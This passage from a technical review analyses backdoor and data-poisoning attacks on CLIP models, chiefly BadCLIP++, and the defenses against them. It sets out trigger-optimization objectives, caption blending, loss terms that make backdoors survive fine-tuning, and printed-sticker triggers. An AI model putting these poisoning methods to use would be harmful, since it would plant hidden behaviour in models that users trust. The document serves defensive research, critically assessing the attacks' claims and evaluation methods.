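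The tests covered the established attacks BadNet, WaNet, TrojanAttack and TrojanNet. None of their triggers was designed to survive fine-tuning, and none of the attackers knew about EftCLIP. The detection tests used images that already carried the trigger, and the method recognized 87% to 90% of them. A defender with only clean images would see no such disagreement between the two models.

EftCLIP might well detect that a model backdoored by BadCLIP identifies bananas in images that contain none, but it would then add more banana image-text pairs to the clean data. If images of real bananas help preserve BadCLIP's trigger, as the attack's design assumes, those pairs could make the backdoor harder to remove.

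*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* offers an image filter for people who can't retrain the model. The filter finds the region of each incoming image that shifts the embedding most and paints over it, but the backdoor remains in the model.

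## BadCLIP++: shaping the trigger and the weights against forgetting

Liang and colleagues posted BadCLIP++, an extended version of the BadCLIP paper, as a preprint on 19 February 2026. The attack has two parts. The first changes only the poisoned pairs, so a data-only attacker could use it. The second adds two terms to the training loss, which only a training-control attacker can do. With both parts, BadCLIP++ kept an ASR above 96% after CleanerCLIP and UBT, two defenses that almost completely removed BadCLIP in the same tests.

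BadCLIP++ addresses two weaknesses of earlier attacks. First, a filter can look for poisoned pairs whose image and caption don't match, such as a photo of a dog with a caption about bananas. Second, when poisoned pairs make up a small share of the data, later training on clean pairs tends to gradually remove the backdoor.

### What a data-only attacker can change

BadCLIP gives each poisoned image a caption about bananas, whereas BadCLIP++ keeps the image's own caption and inserts a phrase about bananas at a random position. For example, "a brown dog runs across the grass" might become "a brown dog a ripe banana runs across the grass". Most of the caption still describes the image, so a model that compares the two rates them as less mismatched.

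Many of these captions would look odd to a human reader, although Liang and colleagues describe them as natural. Better-written captions work less well. With the same trigger and no defense, random insertion gave an ASR of 91.82%, while captions that a large language model had rewritten to include bananas gave 79.56%. Adding the phrase at the end gave 71.63%, and setting it into the sentence as a grammatical aside gave 0.53%.

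Blending also weakens the attack, because the caption describes both a dog and a banana. Replacing BadCLIP's own captions with blended ones reduced its ASR before any defense from 98.81% to 63.22%. The other data-only changes make up for this loss.

In BadCLIP++, the attacker poisons pairs whose blended captions, taken together, have an average embedding close to that of real captions about bananas. This raised ASR to 98.92%, from 91.82% for randomly chosen pairs. Choosing the captions that were individually closest to the banana captions gave 94.52%, and BadCLIP's mix of similar, dissimilar and random images gave 92.77%.

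The trigger changes too. It is a small black-and-white pattern that resembles a QR code, and its position varies from image to image. As in BadCLIP, the attacker optimizes it on a frozen clean model. BadCLIP compared each triggered image with a photo of a banana and with its own original, whereas BadCLIP++ treats the triggered images as a group. Let $\hat{u}_i$ be the embedding of triggered image $i$, $c_{\text{trig}}$ the average of all $n$ such embeddings, and $c_{\text{target}}$ the average embedding of real banana photos. Two of the objectives are

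$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{u}_i - c_{\text{trig}}\rVert^2, \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}} = \max\bigl(\lVert c_{\text{trig}} - c_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 - r^2,\; 0\bigr),
$$

where $r$ is the distance that the attacker tolerates. The first is small when all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, whatever they show. The second is zero once the center of that group is within $r$ of the center of the real bananas. A third objective, kept from BadCLIP, brings triggered images close to captions about bananas.

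A tight group of triggered images should be harder to remove than a scattered one. If the images are spread out, some lie near the boundary with another class, and a small change in the weights can move them across it. A group near the center of the target class has few such images. It also narrows the gap between triggered images and real bananas, which CBPT's class prompts seem to rely on.

In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the embeddings, the triggered images covered about 28% less area for BadCLIP++ than for BadCLIP. Because t-SNE distorts distances, this is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

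As with BadCLIP, even a data-only attacker needs a clean CLIP model to optimize the trigger on, but not access to the victim's model.

### How well the blended pairs hide

Liang and colleagues tested three filters for detecting poisoned pairs. VDC, the most relevant to blended captions, uses a multimodal language model to generate questions about each image and check the answers against the caption. It detected 58.21% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, compared with 64.35% for BadCLIP and 89.23% for BadNet. It also flagged 29.43% of the clean pairs.

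Blending therefore hides only a few more pairs than BadCLIP's full banana captions do. But about 630 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs would remain after this filter, which could be enough to plant a backdoor. The paper doesn't report the ASR of a model trained on the filtered data.

A second filter, DAO, looks for images with unusual embeddings and caught 68.38%. The third, PSBD, disturbs the model at random and flags examples whose predictions change more than the median. It caught only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ pairs while flagging about half of the clean ones. Flagging half of the data at random would have caught about half of the poisoned pairs, so the BadCLIP++ pairs are unusually stable under disturbance. Liang and colleagues take the 0.3% as nearly perfect concealment, but a defender who reversed the rule would catch 99.7% of the poisoned pairs while discarding about half of the clean data.

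### What only a training-control attacker can add

The second layer acts on the model's weights during poisoning. The alignment term is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALIGN}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\bigl(1 - \cos(\hat{u}_i, \hat{v}_i)\bigr),
$$

where $S$ is the set of poisoned pairs and $\hat{v}_i$ is the embedding of the blended caption. It pulls each triggered image directly towards its caption. The ordinary contrastive loss does this as well, but it averages over the whole batch, in which poisoned pairs are rare. The extra term gives them more influence than their number would.

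The other term uses elastic weight consolidation, a method that other researchers developed to stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_{n} F_n\,(\theta_n - \theta_n^{0})^2
$$

Here $\theta_n$ is one of the model's weights, $\theta_n^{0}$ is its value before poisoning, and $F_n$ estimates how much performance on clean data depends on it. Moving an important weight increases the loss sharply, so training has to put the backdoor mainly in weights that matter less for clean images. This preserves clean accuracy and keeps the poisoned model close to the original.

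An attacker who only posts pairs on the web can't impose either term, because the victim chooses the loss.

### The gradient-alignment theorem

Liang and colleagues also state a theorem, which gives a condition under which clean fine-tuning shouldn't work against the backdoor. Let $c_{\text{other}}$ be the average embedding of clean images from classes other than the target. The condition compares two distances:

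$$
m = \lVert c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{other}}\rVert, \qquad d = \lVert c_{\text{trig}} - c_{\text{target}}\rVert
$$

The margin $m$ measures how well the model separates bananas from everything else, and $d$ measures how far the triggered group is from the bananas. A third quantity, $\kappa$, describes how unevenly the embeddings respond to changes in the weights. It is 1 if the weights can move the embeddings equally easily in every direction, and larger otherwise. The theorem states that

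$$
m > \kappa\, d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle g_{\text{clean}},\, g_{\text{bd}}\rangle \ge 0 ,
$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{bd}}$ are the gradients of the contrastive loss on clean pairs and on triggered pairs. In words, if the triggered images are close enough to the target class, relative to the distance between that class and the others, a step that improves the model on clean pairs doesn't directly oppose the backdoor.

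The idea behind the proof is that training on clean bananas moves embeddings in the direction from $c_{\text{other}}$ to $c_{\text{target}}$, while training on triggered images moves them in the direction from $c_{\text{other}}$ to $c_{\text{trig}}$. When $c_{\text{target}}$ and $c_{\text{trig}}$ are close together, these directions are nearly the same. The factor $\kappa$ is needed because gradient descent changes embeddings only through the weights, and if embeddings respond unevenly to weight changes, similar directions can produce dissimilar weight changes. For example, if $m = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$, the condition holds only if $\kappa$ is below 4. Liang and colleagues don't report $\kappa$ for any model, so it's unknown whether real CLIP models meet the condition.

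A second result limits how much one step of fine-tuning can raise the loss on triggered pairs:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}^{\text{after}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}^{\text{before}} \le -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}}, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2
$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss. The first term helps the attacker when the gradients agree, while the second always helps the defender and grows with the square of the learning rate. The learning rate must therefore be small enough for the bound to guarantee that the backdoor loss doesn't rise.

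### How far the theorem reaches

The paper's measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning takes larger steps than the bound allows. Liang and colleagues estimate the largest curvature at $1.6 \times 10^5$ for BadCLIP++, about half of BadCLIP's, and the median cosine between the two gradients at 0.0522. If both gradients have the same length, the bound guarantees persistence only for learning rates up to $2 \times 0.0522 / (1.6 \times 10^5)$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The fine-tuning defenses in their tests used $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, about seven times that limit.

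This calculation is rough because the gradients' lengths are unknown and the defenses used an optimizer (AdamW) that rescales each step. With a larger step, this proof can't explain why the model remembers the backdoor, but that doesn't mean the model will forget it.

The result also covers only one step. Ten epochs on 100,000 pairs in batches of 64 take about 15,600 steps, and the condition would have to hold at each of them. Liang and colleagues argue that the alignment term and the penalty on moving weights keep the model in the region where the proof applies. But the attacker uses these terms only during poisoning. The defender's loss doesn't contain them, so nothing prevents the model from leaving the region during fine-tuning.

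The proof makes two further simplifications. It takes $c_{\text{target}}$ from clean images in the batch, although few batches contain a banana. If the 1,900 banana pairs used to optimize the trigger are most of those in CC3M, only about 1 in 25 random batches of 64 would include one. The proof also assumes that a change in the weights affects photos of bananas and triggered photos of dogs in the same way. This skips the central difficulty in proving that a backdoor persists, because only the photos' embeddings are similar, and the same change could affect the two kinds of photo differently.

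The theorem assumes that the clean loss is CLIP's plain contrastive loss. CleanCLIP adds a self-supervised loss, whose gradient may oppose the backdoor even when the contrastive gradient doesn't. CleanerCLIP, PAR and UBT also go beyond the contrastive loss. The theorem doesn't cover any of these methods, so BadCLIP++'s high ASR after CleanCLIP is supported only by experiment.

To check the theorem, Liang and colleagues compared gradients from clean and triggered batches. They counted only cases in which the triggered group was already tight and close to the target.

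| Model | Average cosine between gradients | Share of batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | −0.0014 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | −0.0080 | 39.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 0.0349 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++ after CleanCLIP | 0.0449 | 92.2% |

The shares all match whole numbers out of 64, so each row probably comes from 64 batches. The difference between the attacks is clear and goes in the predicted direction. But a cosine of 0.0349 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so on average clean training barely reinforces the BadCLIP++ backdoor. In a quarter of the batches, the gradients opposed each other, so the theorem's condition or one of its assumptions must have failed there.

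### Results under the defenses

The table shows both attacks in the common setup. The BadCLIP++ figures are for the complete attack. TSC is a defense that retrains the model in two stages, and ABL is the Anti-Backdoor Learning method discussed earlier.

| Defense | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP++ | CA, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.81% | 99.99% | 58.92% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.50% | 99.99% | 54.12% |
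| CleanCLIP | 89.60% | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.61% | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| TSC | 96.57% | 99.99% | 55.51% |
| ABL | 99.68% | 99.91% | 45.62% |
| UBT | 0.02% | 98.67% | 57.20% |
| RoCLIP | 90.13% | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.12% | 0.37% | 15.21% |

The results against CleanerCLIP and UBT are the strongest evidence that BadCLIP++ improves on BadCLIP, which both defenses nearly eliminated. Blended captions may explain part of the UBT result, because UBT begins by looking for pairs whose image and caption don't match. The paper doesn't report how many poisoned pairs UBT found, so this is a guess.

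The results against TSC, ABL and RoCLIP are weaker evidence that the optimized trigger helps, because BadNet also kept an ASR above 90% against all three without one. SafeCLIP stops both attacks but ruins the model's accuracy, as it did with the older triggers.

These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the ASR stays above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, with a drop in clean accuracy below 0.8%. Liang and colleagues report an ASR for only the eight defenses in the table, and only four of those figures exceed 99.90%. They evaluated the other eleven, which try to detect poisoned data, backdoored models or triggered images, by detection performance. The drop below 0.8% is the difference between a clean and a poisoned model before any defense. After the same defense, the poisoned model was 0.9 to 5.7 points less accurate than the clean one.

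BadCLIP++ usually evaded the detectors. DECREE flagged it in 10% of tests, compared with 30% for BadCLIP and none for clean models. Two other model detectors flagged it in 30% and 20% of tests, and both wrongly flagged clean models in 10%. All of these rates are multiples of 10%, so each may come from only ten tests.

BadCLIP++ also remained effective in search, where 96.62% of triggered queries returned the target first after CleanCLIP with COCO data, compared with 58.90% for BadCLIP. With a linear probe on ImageNet and no defense, the ASR was 87.43% for BadCLIP++ and 76.00% for BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues had reported 99.14% for BadCLIP with a linear probe in 2024, so the two probes evidently differed.

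The defenses' settings matter here, as they did for BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at the same low learning rate as in 2024, although Singh and colleagues had removed much more of BadCLIP's backdoor with a higher one. The BadCLIP++ paper reports no run at a higher rate and doesn't test PAR, CBPT, InverTune or full supervised fine-tuning on labeled images.

### What remains without control of training

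Liang and colleagues built the attack up one part at a time. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Who can use it | ASR, no defense | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Data-only | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| Blended captions | Data-only | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| Trigger group near the target | Data-only | 84.30% | 81.83% | 55.08% |
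| Tight trigger group | Data-only | 91.82% | 89.61% | 66.23% |
| Selected pairs | Data-only | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
| Alignment term | Training-control | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| Penalty on moving important weights | Training-control | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

After CleanCLIP, the data-only version of BadCLIP++ has an ASR of 81.13%, lower than BadCLIP's 89.60%. Its better trigger and selection of pairs don't fully compensate for the blended captions. A data-only attacker who switches from BadCLIP to BadCLIP++ therefore gets pairs that are somewhat harder to find, but a backdoor that is easier to remove. (The text of the paper gives 89.61% as the result of the tight trigger group after CleanCLIP. According to the table, that is the figure after plain fine-tuning, and the one after CleanCLIP is 66.23%.)

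The alignment term then raises the ASR after CleanCLIP by almost 19 points, to 99.98%. The near-perfect persistence reported in the abstract therefore depends on the attacker controlling training. The penalty on moving important weights doesn't raise the ASR after CleanCLIP and raises it by less than three points after plain fine-tuning, though it increases clean accuracy from 58.54% to 58.92%.

In the alignment row, plain fine-tuning lowers ASR to 97.34%, while CleanCLIP, which adds a second loss to the same contrastive loss, leaves it at 99.98%. For nearly every other attack in the paper, CleanCLIP removes more of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning does. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so this reversal could be chance.

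Not every attacker needs the complete attack or can carry it out. Someone who trains and publishes a model has no reason to disguise the captions, because users never see them. Someone who plants pairs on the web has good reason to disguise the captions but can't add the alignment term. An attacker would want both on a platform where customers train their own models and the provider can inspect the data and the trained model, which is the setting UBT assumes.

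For an attacker who controls training, the natural test would combine BadCLIP's full banana captions with the alignment term. Liang and colleagues don't report this test, but the combination might work just as well without any of the new data-only parts.

BadCLIP++ also doesn't repeat the step-by-step test with CleanerCLIP or UBT. The 96.32% and 98.67% are for the complete attack, so it's unclear whether the data-only version would survive either defense. A victim who trains with RoCLIP chooses the loss, so the attacker can't add terms to it. But the paper doesn't state whether the attacker's terms were active in the RoCLIP test, so the 97.05% may not be for the data-only version either.

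The best evidence for the data-only layer comes from tests on other models. Liang and colleagues optimized the poison on CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, removed the special loss terms, and used the same poisoned samples on models with different architectures. Under a linear probe, ASR was 98.74% on CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, 78.87% on ALBEF, 86.11% on FLAVA and 76.92% on UniCL. BadCLIP's figures were about three to nine points lower. So the attacker doesn't have to know the victim's architecture. But none of these models had gone through a defense, so the test doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive one.

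Even for an attacker with full control, using fewer poisoned pairs made the backdoor weaker and less resistant to CleanCLIP. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues used the backdoor as a watermark that lets an owner recognize a copied model. They measured the share of triggered images whose embeddings fell close to the trigger group. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, CleanCLIP lowered this share from 98.54% to 97.12%. With 1,000 pairs, it lowered the share from 90.31% to 82.31%.

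### Printed triggers

A trigger that works in a digital file may fail once someone prints and photographs it. Liang and colleagues printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of objects, including fruit, vegetables, dishes and food packages. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting, and sometimes partly covering or slightly bending the sticker.

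BadCLIP++ succeeded in 65.03% of these photographs, BadNet in 17.86% and TrojVQA in 16.00%. BadCLIP, BadEncoder and VLTrojan never succeeded, although BadCLIP's digital ASR was 98.81%. BadCLIP's optimized patch depends on exact colors, which a printer and a camera both change, and the attacker always placed it in the center of the training images. A black-and-white pattern loses less in printing, and training with random positions prepares the model for a sticker anywhere in the picture.

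The test supports the claim that a printed BadCLIP++ trigger can work, but the 65.03% is hard to generalize. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of photographs, and many of the objects were fruit and vegetables, which may be easier to mistake for a banana than most things. They note that the trigger remains sensitive to camera angle, lighting and partial covering. They applied no defense to the model in this test.

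### Replications and newer defenses

As of early October 2026, BadCLIP++ seems to have no independent replication or published reply. All of its results come from the group that designed it. However, several defenses from 2026 work in ways that are relevant to its design.

CASCADE, the data filter in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, looks for two signs of poisoning that blended captions are meant to hide. It first finds the pairs whose captions differ most from a text representation generated from the image. It then looks for other captions that resemble those, because poisoned captions about one target tend to cluster. On CC3M, it wrongly flagged an average of 5.79% of clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned one. The paper describes poisoned captions as template sentences with the target's name filled in. Blended captions keep most of their original words, so they should match their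 images better and resemble each other less, which would make them a harder test for the filter.

Resistance to forgetting doesn't help a backdoor against a defense that leaves the weights unchanged. The image filter in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* hides one grid cell of the image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Placing the trigger at a random position doesn't hide it from this search, and a patch that makes CLIP classify a dog as a banana has to move the embedding a long way.

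GARD, the defense by Wang and colleagues, changes the weights, but it trains with more than the plain contrastive loss that the theorem covers. For each clean image, it finds faint noise and a visible patch that move the embedding as far as possible. It then trains the model to give the altered images the same embedding as the original, while the contrastive loss keeps images and captions matched. The defender doesn't have to guess the target or reconstruct the trigger.

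In one test, the real BadCLIP trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the lower right corner and the target was "mushroom". Wang and colleagues optimized a 32 × 32 patch in the center without using the target, and it still raised the probability of "mushroom" more than that of any other of the 1,000 classes. The full defense reduced BadCLIP's ASR to below 1% on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. BadCLIP++ was not among the six attacks they tested. Its trigger is also a small patch, so GARD's search might expose it the same way, but the alignment term could make the link harder to remove by training once found.

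## Does knowing the defense in advance favor the attacker?

CleanerCLIP and UBT almost completely removed BadCLIP, an older attack. BadCLIP++ came later and survived both defenses. The newer method won each time, but attackers and defenders don't simply take turns. They act at different times and with different information, and the attacker can act again after the defender has finished.

### The order of moves

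The attacker has to commit to an attack before the defender responds. In Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a clean CLIP model on poisoned data, publishes it, and cannot change its weights once a user has downloaded it. An attacker who can only poison data commits even earlier, because the poisoned pairs may sit on the web for years before anyone trains on them.

The defender acts after the attacker and can choose a method, a clean dataset and settings that the attacker didn't foresee. However, the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target label, so they can measure clean accuracy but not ASR.

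After the cleaning, the attacker still chooses which images to submit to the model. Those images don't have to carry exactly the same trigger as the poisoned pairs.

A standard inequality from game theory shows what the order is worth. Let $a$ be an attack and $d$ a defense that keeps accuracy acceptable. Then

$$
\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d)\;\le\;\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d).
$$

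On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best response; on the right, the order is reversed. Knowing the opponent's choice never hurts, and the gap between the two sides is the value of that knowledge.

Four results from the BadCLIP++ paper illustrate the gap. Each cell gives the ASR after the defense.

| Attack | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | If the defender knows the attack |
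|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 17.13% | 38.77% | 17.13% |
| BadCLIP | 89.60% | 1.61% | 1.61% |
| If the attacker knows the defense | 89.60% | 38.77% | |

If the defender knows the attack, the attacker's best choice is BadNet, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.13%. If the attacker knows the defense, the defender's best choice is CleanerCLIP, and the attacker responds with BadNet for an ASR of 38.77%. An attacker who expects CleanerCLIP therefore does better with BadNet's patch of random noise than with BadCLIP's optimized patch. If neither side knows the other's choice, the defender can choose at random, and using CleanCLIP about a third of the time keeps the average ASR near 31% against either attack.

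Adding BadCLIP++ removes most of this gap. When the attacker controls training, BadCLIP++ survives both defenses almost intact, so the attacker hardly needs to know which one the defender will use. The defender then needs a method that isn't in this table.

A real defender's position is between the two sides of the inequality. Moving second helps the defender less than the left side implies because the attack is hidden, but the right side is too pessimistic because an attacker rarely knows the exact data and settings the defender will use.

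### Why the attacker might have the advantage

An attacker can test an attack in advance because the main defenses and OpenAI's CLIP are public. The attacker can poison a copy of the model, clean it with each known defense, measure the remaining ASR and change the attack until it survives. The defender can't test a defense against the real trigger in the same way.

Liang and colleagues had results from CleanCLIP when they chose the settings for both attacks. For BadCLIP, they plotted ASR before and after CleanCLIP for patches between 4 and 64 pixels wide and for between 75 and 3,000 poisoned pairs, then chose a width of 16 pixels and 1,500 pairs. For BadCLIP++, they tried several weights for the alignment term and chose 0.008, and they report an ASR of 99.98% after fine-tuning with that weight. Their main results give the same figure for CleanCLIP, so they probably chose the weight with that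 defense in mind.

Rehearsing the defense also takes little compute. Training on a poisoned set of 500,000 pairs for ten epochs and then fine-tuning on 250,000 clean pairs for five means processing 6.25 million pairs, less than 2% of one pass through the 400 million pairs on which OpenAI trained CLIP. An attacker with modest resources could try dozens of variants.

The attacker also has the easier goal, because one surviving backdoor is enough, while the defender has to remove every backdoor that might be present and keep the model useful. SafeCLIP, for example, stopped BadCLIP++ only by ruining the model's accuracy.

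### Why the defender might have the advantage

An attacker who tests an attack against defenses in advance can prepare only for the defenses and settings they think to try. The clearest evidence comes from *Perturb and Recover*, where changing CleanCLIP's settings cut BadCLIP's remaining attack success rate from 89.60% to 40.1%.

The stronger cleaning run, by Singh and colleagues, didn't need much more computation than the one in BadCLIP. BadCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs, or one million in total, with a learning rate of 0.0000045. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs for five epochs, or 1.25 million in total, with a rate of 0.00002. Their batches were four times as large, so the model received fewer than a third as many updates, but each could change the weights more because the learning rate was higher.

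They had tuned these settings on their own striped patch, without looking at BadCLIP's ASR. Any defender could do the same by backdooring a clean model, finding settings that remove the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and applying those settings to the suspect model. It wouldn't always work. On ViT-B/32, the settings tuned on stripes left the ASR of Blended-Triangles at 91.4%.

Another result from the same paper suggests that BadCLIP's advantage over simple triggers is smaller than it looked. With 0.25% of the training pairs poisoned, the striped patch had an ASR of about 40% after the stronger version of CleanCLIP and 19% after PAR. BadCLIP, with 0.3% poisoned, had ASRs of 40.1% and 30.4%. So the optimized patch did no better than the stripes after CleanCLIP, though it still did better after PAR. The comparison is imperfect because Singh and colleagues poisoned their model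 with a learning rate ten times as high as the one used for BadCLIP, but for half as many epochs.

Who has the advantage also depends partly on the model's age. An attacker who publishes a model today can test its backdoor against every defense published so far, but one who planted a backdoor in 2023 couldn't test it against a defense from 2026. Users who keep an old model can therefore benefit from cleaning it again when a better method appears.

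### Who tested which attack against which defense

The table lists the main tests on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, with ASR after the defense in the last column. "Pairs only" means that the attacker needs to control only the poisoned data. BadCLIP assumes that the attacker controls training but keeps the ordinary loss, while the full BadCLIP++ attack changes the loss.

| Attack | Defense | Came first | Who ran the test | Tuning of the defense | Attacker's access | ASR |
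|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CleanCLIP | Attack | Bansal and colleagues | Designers' settings | Pairs only | 17% |
| BadNet-Stripes | CleanCLIP | Defense | Singh and colleagues | Re-tuned on this trigger | Pairs only | 62.3% |
| BadNet-Stripes | PAR | Same paper | Singh and colleagues | Tuned on this trigger | Pairs only | 42.4% |
| BadCLIP | CleanCLIP | Defense | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Training, ordinary loss | 89.60% |
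| BadCLIP | CleanCLIP | Defense | Singh and colleagues | Re-tuned on stripes | Training, ordinary loss | 40.1% |
| BadCLIP | PAR | Attack | Singh and colleagues | Tuned on stripes | Training, ordinary loss | 30.4% |
| BadCLIP | CleanerCLIP | Attack | Xun and colleagues | Adjusted for BadCLIP | Training, ordinary loss | 17.85% |
| BadCLIP | UBT | Attack | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Training, ordinary loss | 0.02% |
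| BadCLIP | CBPT | Attack | Kong and colleagues | Designers' settings | Training, ordinary loss | 0.54% |
| BadCLIP | GARD | Attack | Wang and colleagues | Designers' settings | Training, ordinary loss | Below 1% |
| BadCLIP++, data-only version | CleanCLIP | Defense | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Pairs only | 81.13% |
| BadCLIP++, full | CleanCLIP | Defense | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Training, altered loss | 99.98% |
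| BadCLIP++, full | CleanerCLIP | Defense | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Training, altered loss | 96.32% |
| BadCLIP++, full | UBT | Defense | Liang and colleagues | One setting for all attacks | Training, altered loss | 98.67% |

The attack success rate after the defense was at most 30.4% when the defense was newer than the attack, and at least 40.1% when the attack was newer. This doesn't prove that coming second is a decisive advantage, because researchers rarely publish an attack that existing defenses stop, or a defense that fails against existing attacks.

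In most rows, the people who ran the test had also designed the newer method and wanted it to win. The main exception is the 40.1% for BadCLIP after CleanCLIP, since Singh and colleagues designed neither. CleanCLIP was the main rival to their own defense, PAR, so they had a reason to make it look weak. They still found it far more effective than BadCLIP's designers had, which makes the result more convincing.

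The tests of BadCLIP++ against CleanerCLIP and UBT come closest to an attack by a well-informed opponent. Siyuan Liang led the work on BadCLIP++ and had also worked on both defenses, so the attackers knew those defenses as well as anyone.

Nobody seems to have tested PAR against BadCLIP++. PAR is more than a year older, but it isn't among the nineteen defenses in the BadCLIP++ paper. The result is hard to predict. The BadCLIP++ persistence theorem covers only small steps, and PAR moves the embeddings much further, until they are almost at right angles to their old positions. But the attack's alignment term ties triggered images strongly to their captions, and PAR already struggles with some small patches.

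There is also no published test of CBPT, InverTune, GARD or supervised fine-tuning on labeled images against BadCLIP++. The data-only version of BadCLIP++ hasn't been tested against CleanerCLIP or UBT. Neither group that tested CleanerCLIP included the striped patch, although CleanerCLIP did worse than CleanCLIP against an ordinary noise patch in the 2026 comparison. The papers on BadCLIP, PAR and BadCLIP++ don't report testing two cleaning methods in sequence.

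### What a fair adaptive test requires

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the specific defense it will face. Testing a defense $d$ this way means searching for the attack that does best after cleaning:

$$
\max_{a}\ \mathrm{ASR}\bigl(d(M_a)\bigr)
$$

Here $M_a$ is the model that attack $a$ produces, and $d(M_a)$ is the same model after the defense. The attacker must be free to change the trigger, the poisoned pairs and, if they control training, the loss. Testing a new defense against an old attack doesn't answer this question, however strong the old attack was.

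By this standard, the tests so far are weak. When Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model again to test PAR, they didn't adapt the trigger to the defense. The SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP papers each try an attack aimed at part of their own method, and both report that the defense worked. Designers have little incentive to search hard for an attack that breaks their own work, so a separate team should run such tests and report how many variants it tried.

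A fair test should also let the defender re-tune the defense after the attack is fixed, without seeing that trigger's ASR. Both sides should agree beforehand on how much accuracy the defender may give up. Otherwise, the defense's settings can determine whether the attack succeeds. When Singh and colleagues doubled CleanCLIP's training from five epochs to ten, the striped patch's ASR fell from 62.3% to 33.0%, but clean accuracy also fell from 53.0% to 49.7%.

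For optimized triggers, researchers should also report the ASR on the clean model before any poisoning, to separate the backdoor's effect from the patch's own. They should also report results over several runs. After PAR, BadCLIP's ASR had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three runs, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

### Results that don't match between papers

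Four groups ran CleanCLIP against BadCLIP on ResNet-50 and got very different results. The attack success rate (ASR) after CleanCLIP was 94.44% for Kong and colleagues, 89.60% for Liang and colleagues, 69.87% for Xun and colleagues and 40.1% for Singh and colleagues. Accuracy fell by only about one point for Kong and colleagues and by roughly five or six points for the others. An ASR measured after CleanCLIP therefore means little unless the settings and accuracy are reported with it.

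The fine-tuning results in the BadCLIP++ paper also aren't all new measurements. After plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP, the figures for BadNet, Blended, TrojVQA and BadCLIP match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places, for both CA and ASR. Separate training runs would almost never agree this closely, so Liang and colleagues must have copied the older results. Reusing results is reasonable if the conditions are the same, but the figures before the defense changed:

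| Trigger | No defense, 2024 | No defense, 2026 | CleanCLIP, 2024 | CleanCLIP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.34% | 97.00% | 17.13% | 17.13% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 99.62% | 18.43% | 18.43% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 89.48% | 21.72% | 30.89% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 98.25% | 44.30% | 44.30% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 98.81% | 89.60% | 89.60% |

So the 2026 paper seems to compare newly poisoned models before the defense with older models after it. For BadNet and Blended, the mismatch is small and doesn't change the conclusion, but it means these rows don't independently confirm the 2024 results.

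Among the copied rows, only SIG's figures have moved one column to the right. The 2026 paper gives 80.38% after plain fine-tuning, but that was the 2024 figure without any defense. Liang and colleagues cite it as an example of fine-tuning working against pixel-based attacks, though the original 30.89% would have supported that point better. The error doesn't affect the figures for BadCLIP++.

The linear-probe results differ more. On ImageNet, BadCLIP's ASR was 99.14% in the 2024 paper and 76.00% in the 2026 paper. Both papers report the same zero-shot figures for the poisoned model, and their probes had almost equal clean accuracy (64.38% and 64.61%). Neither paper explains the difference in ASR. BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% under the 2026 probe, which is higher than BadCLIP's result in the same test but lower than the 99.14% reported for BadCLIP in 2024. Only the comparison within the 2026 paper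 supports the claim that BadCLIP++ is stronger under linear probing.

The settings explain some other disagreements. The 2026 paper ran RoCLIP for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. Singh and colleagues rejected all rates below 0.000005 because those rates left the striped patch with an ASR of about 85%. When they raised the rate to 0.00002, ASR fell to 45.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 40.7%. So it is unsurprising that RoCLIP failed in the 2026 tests at such a low rate and lost almost no accuracy.

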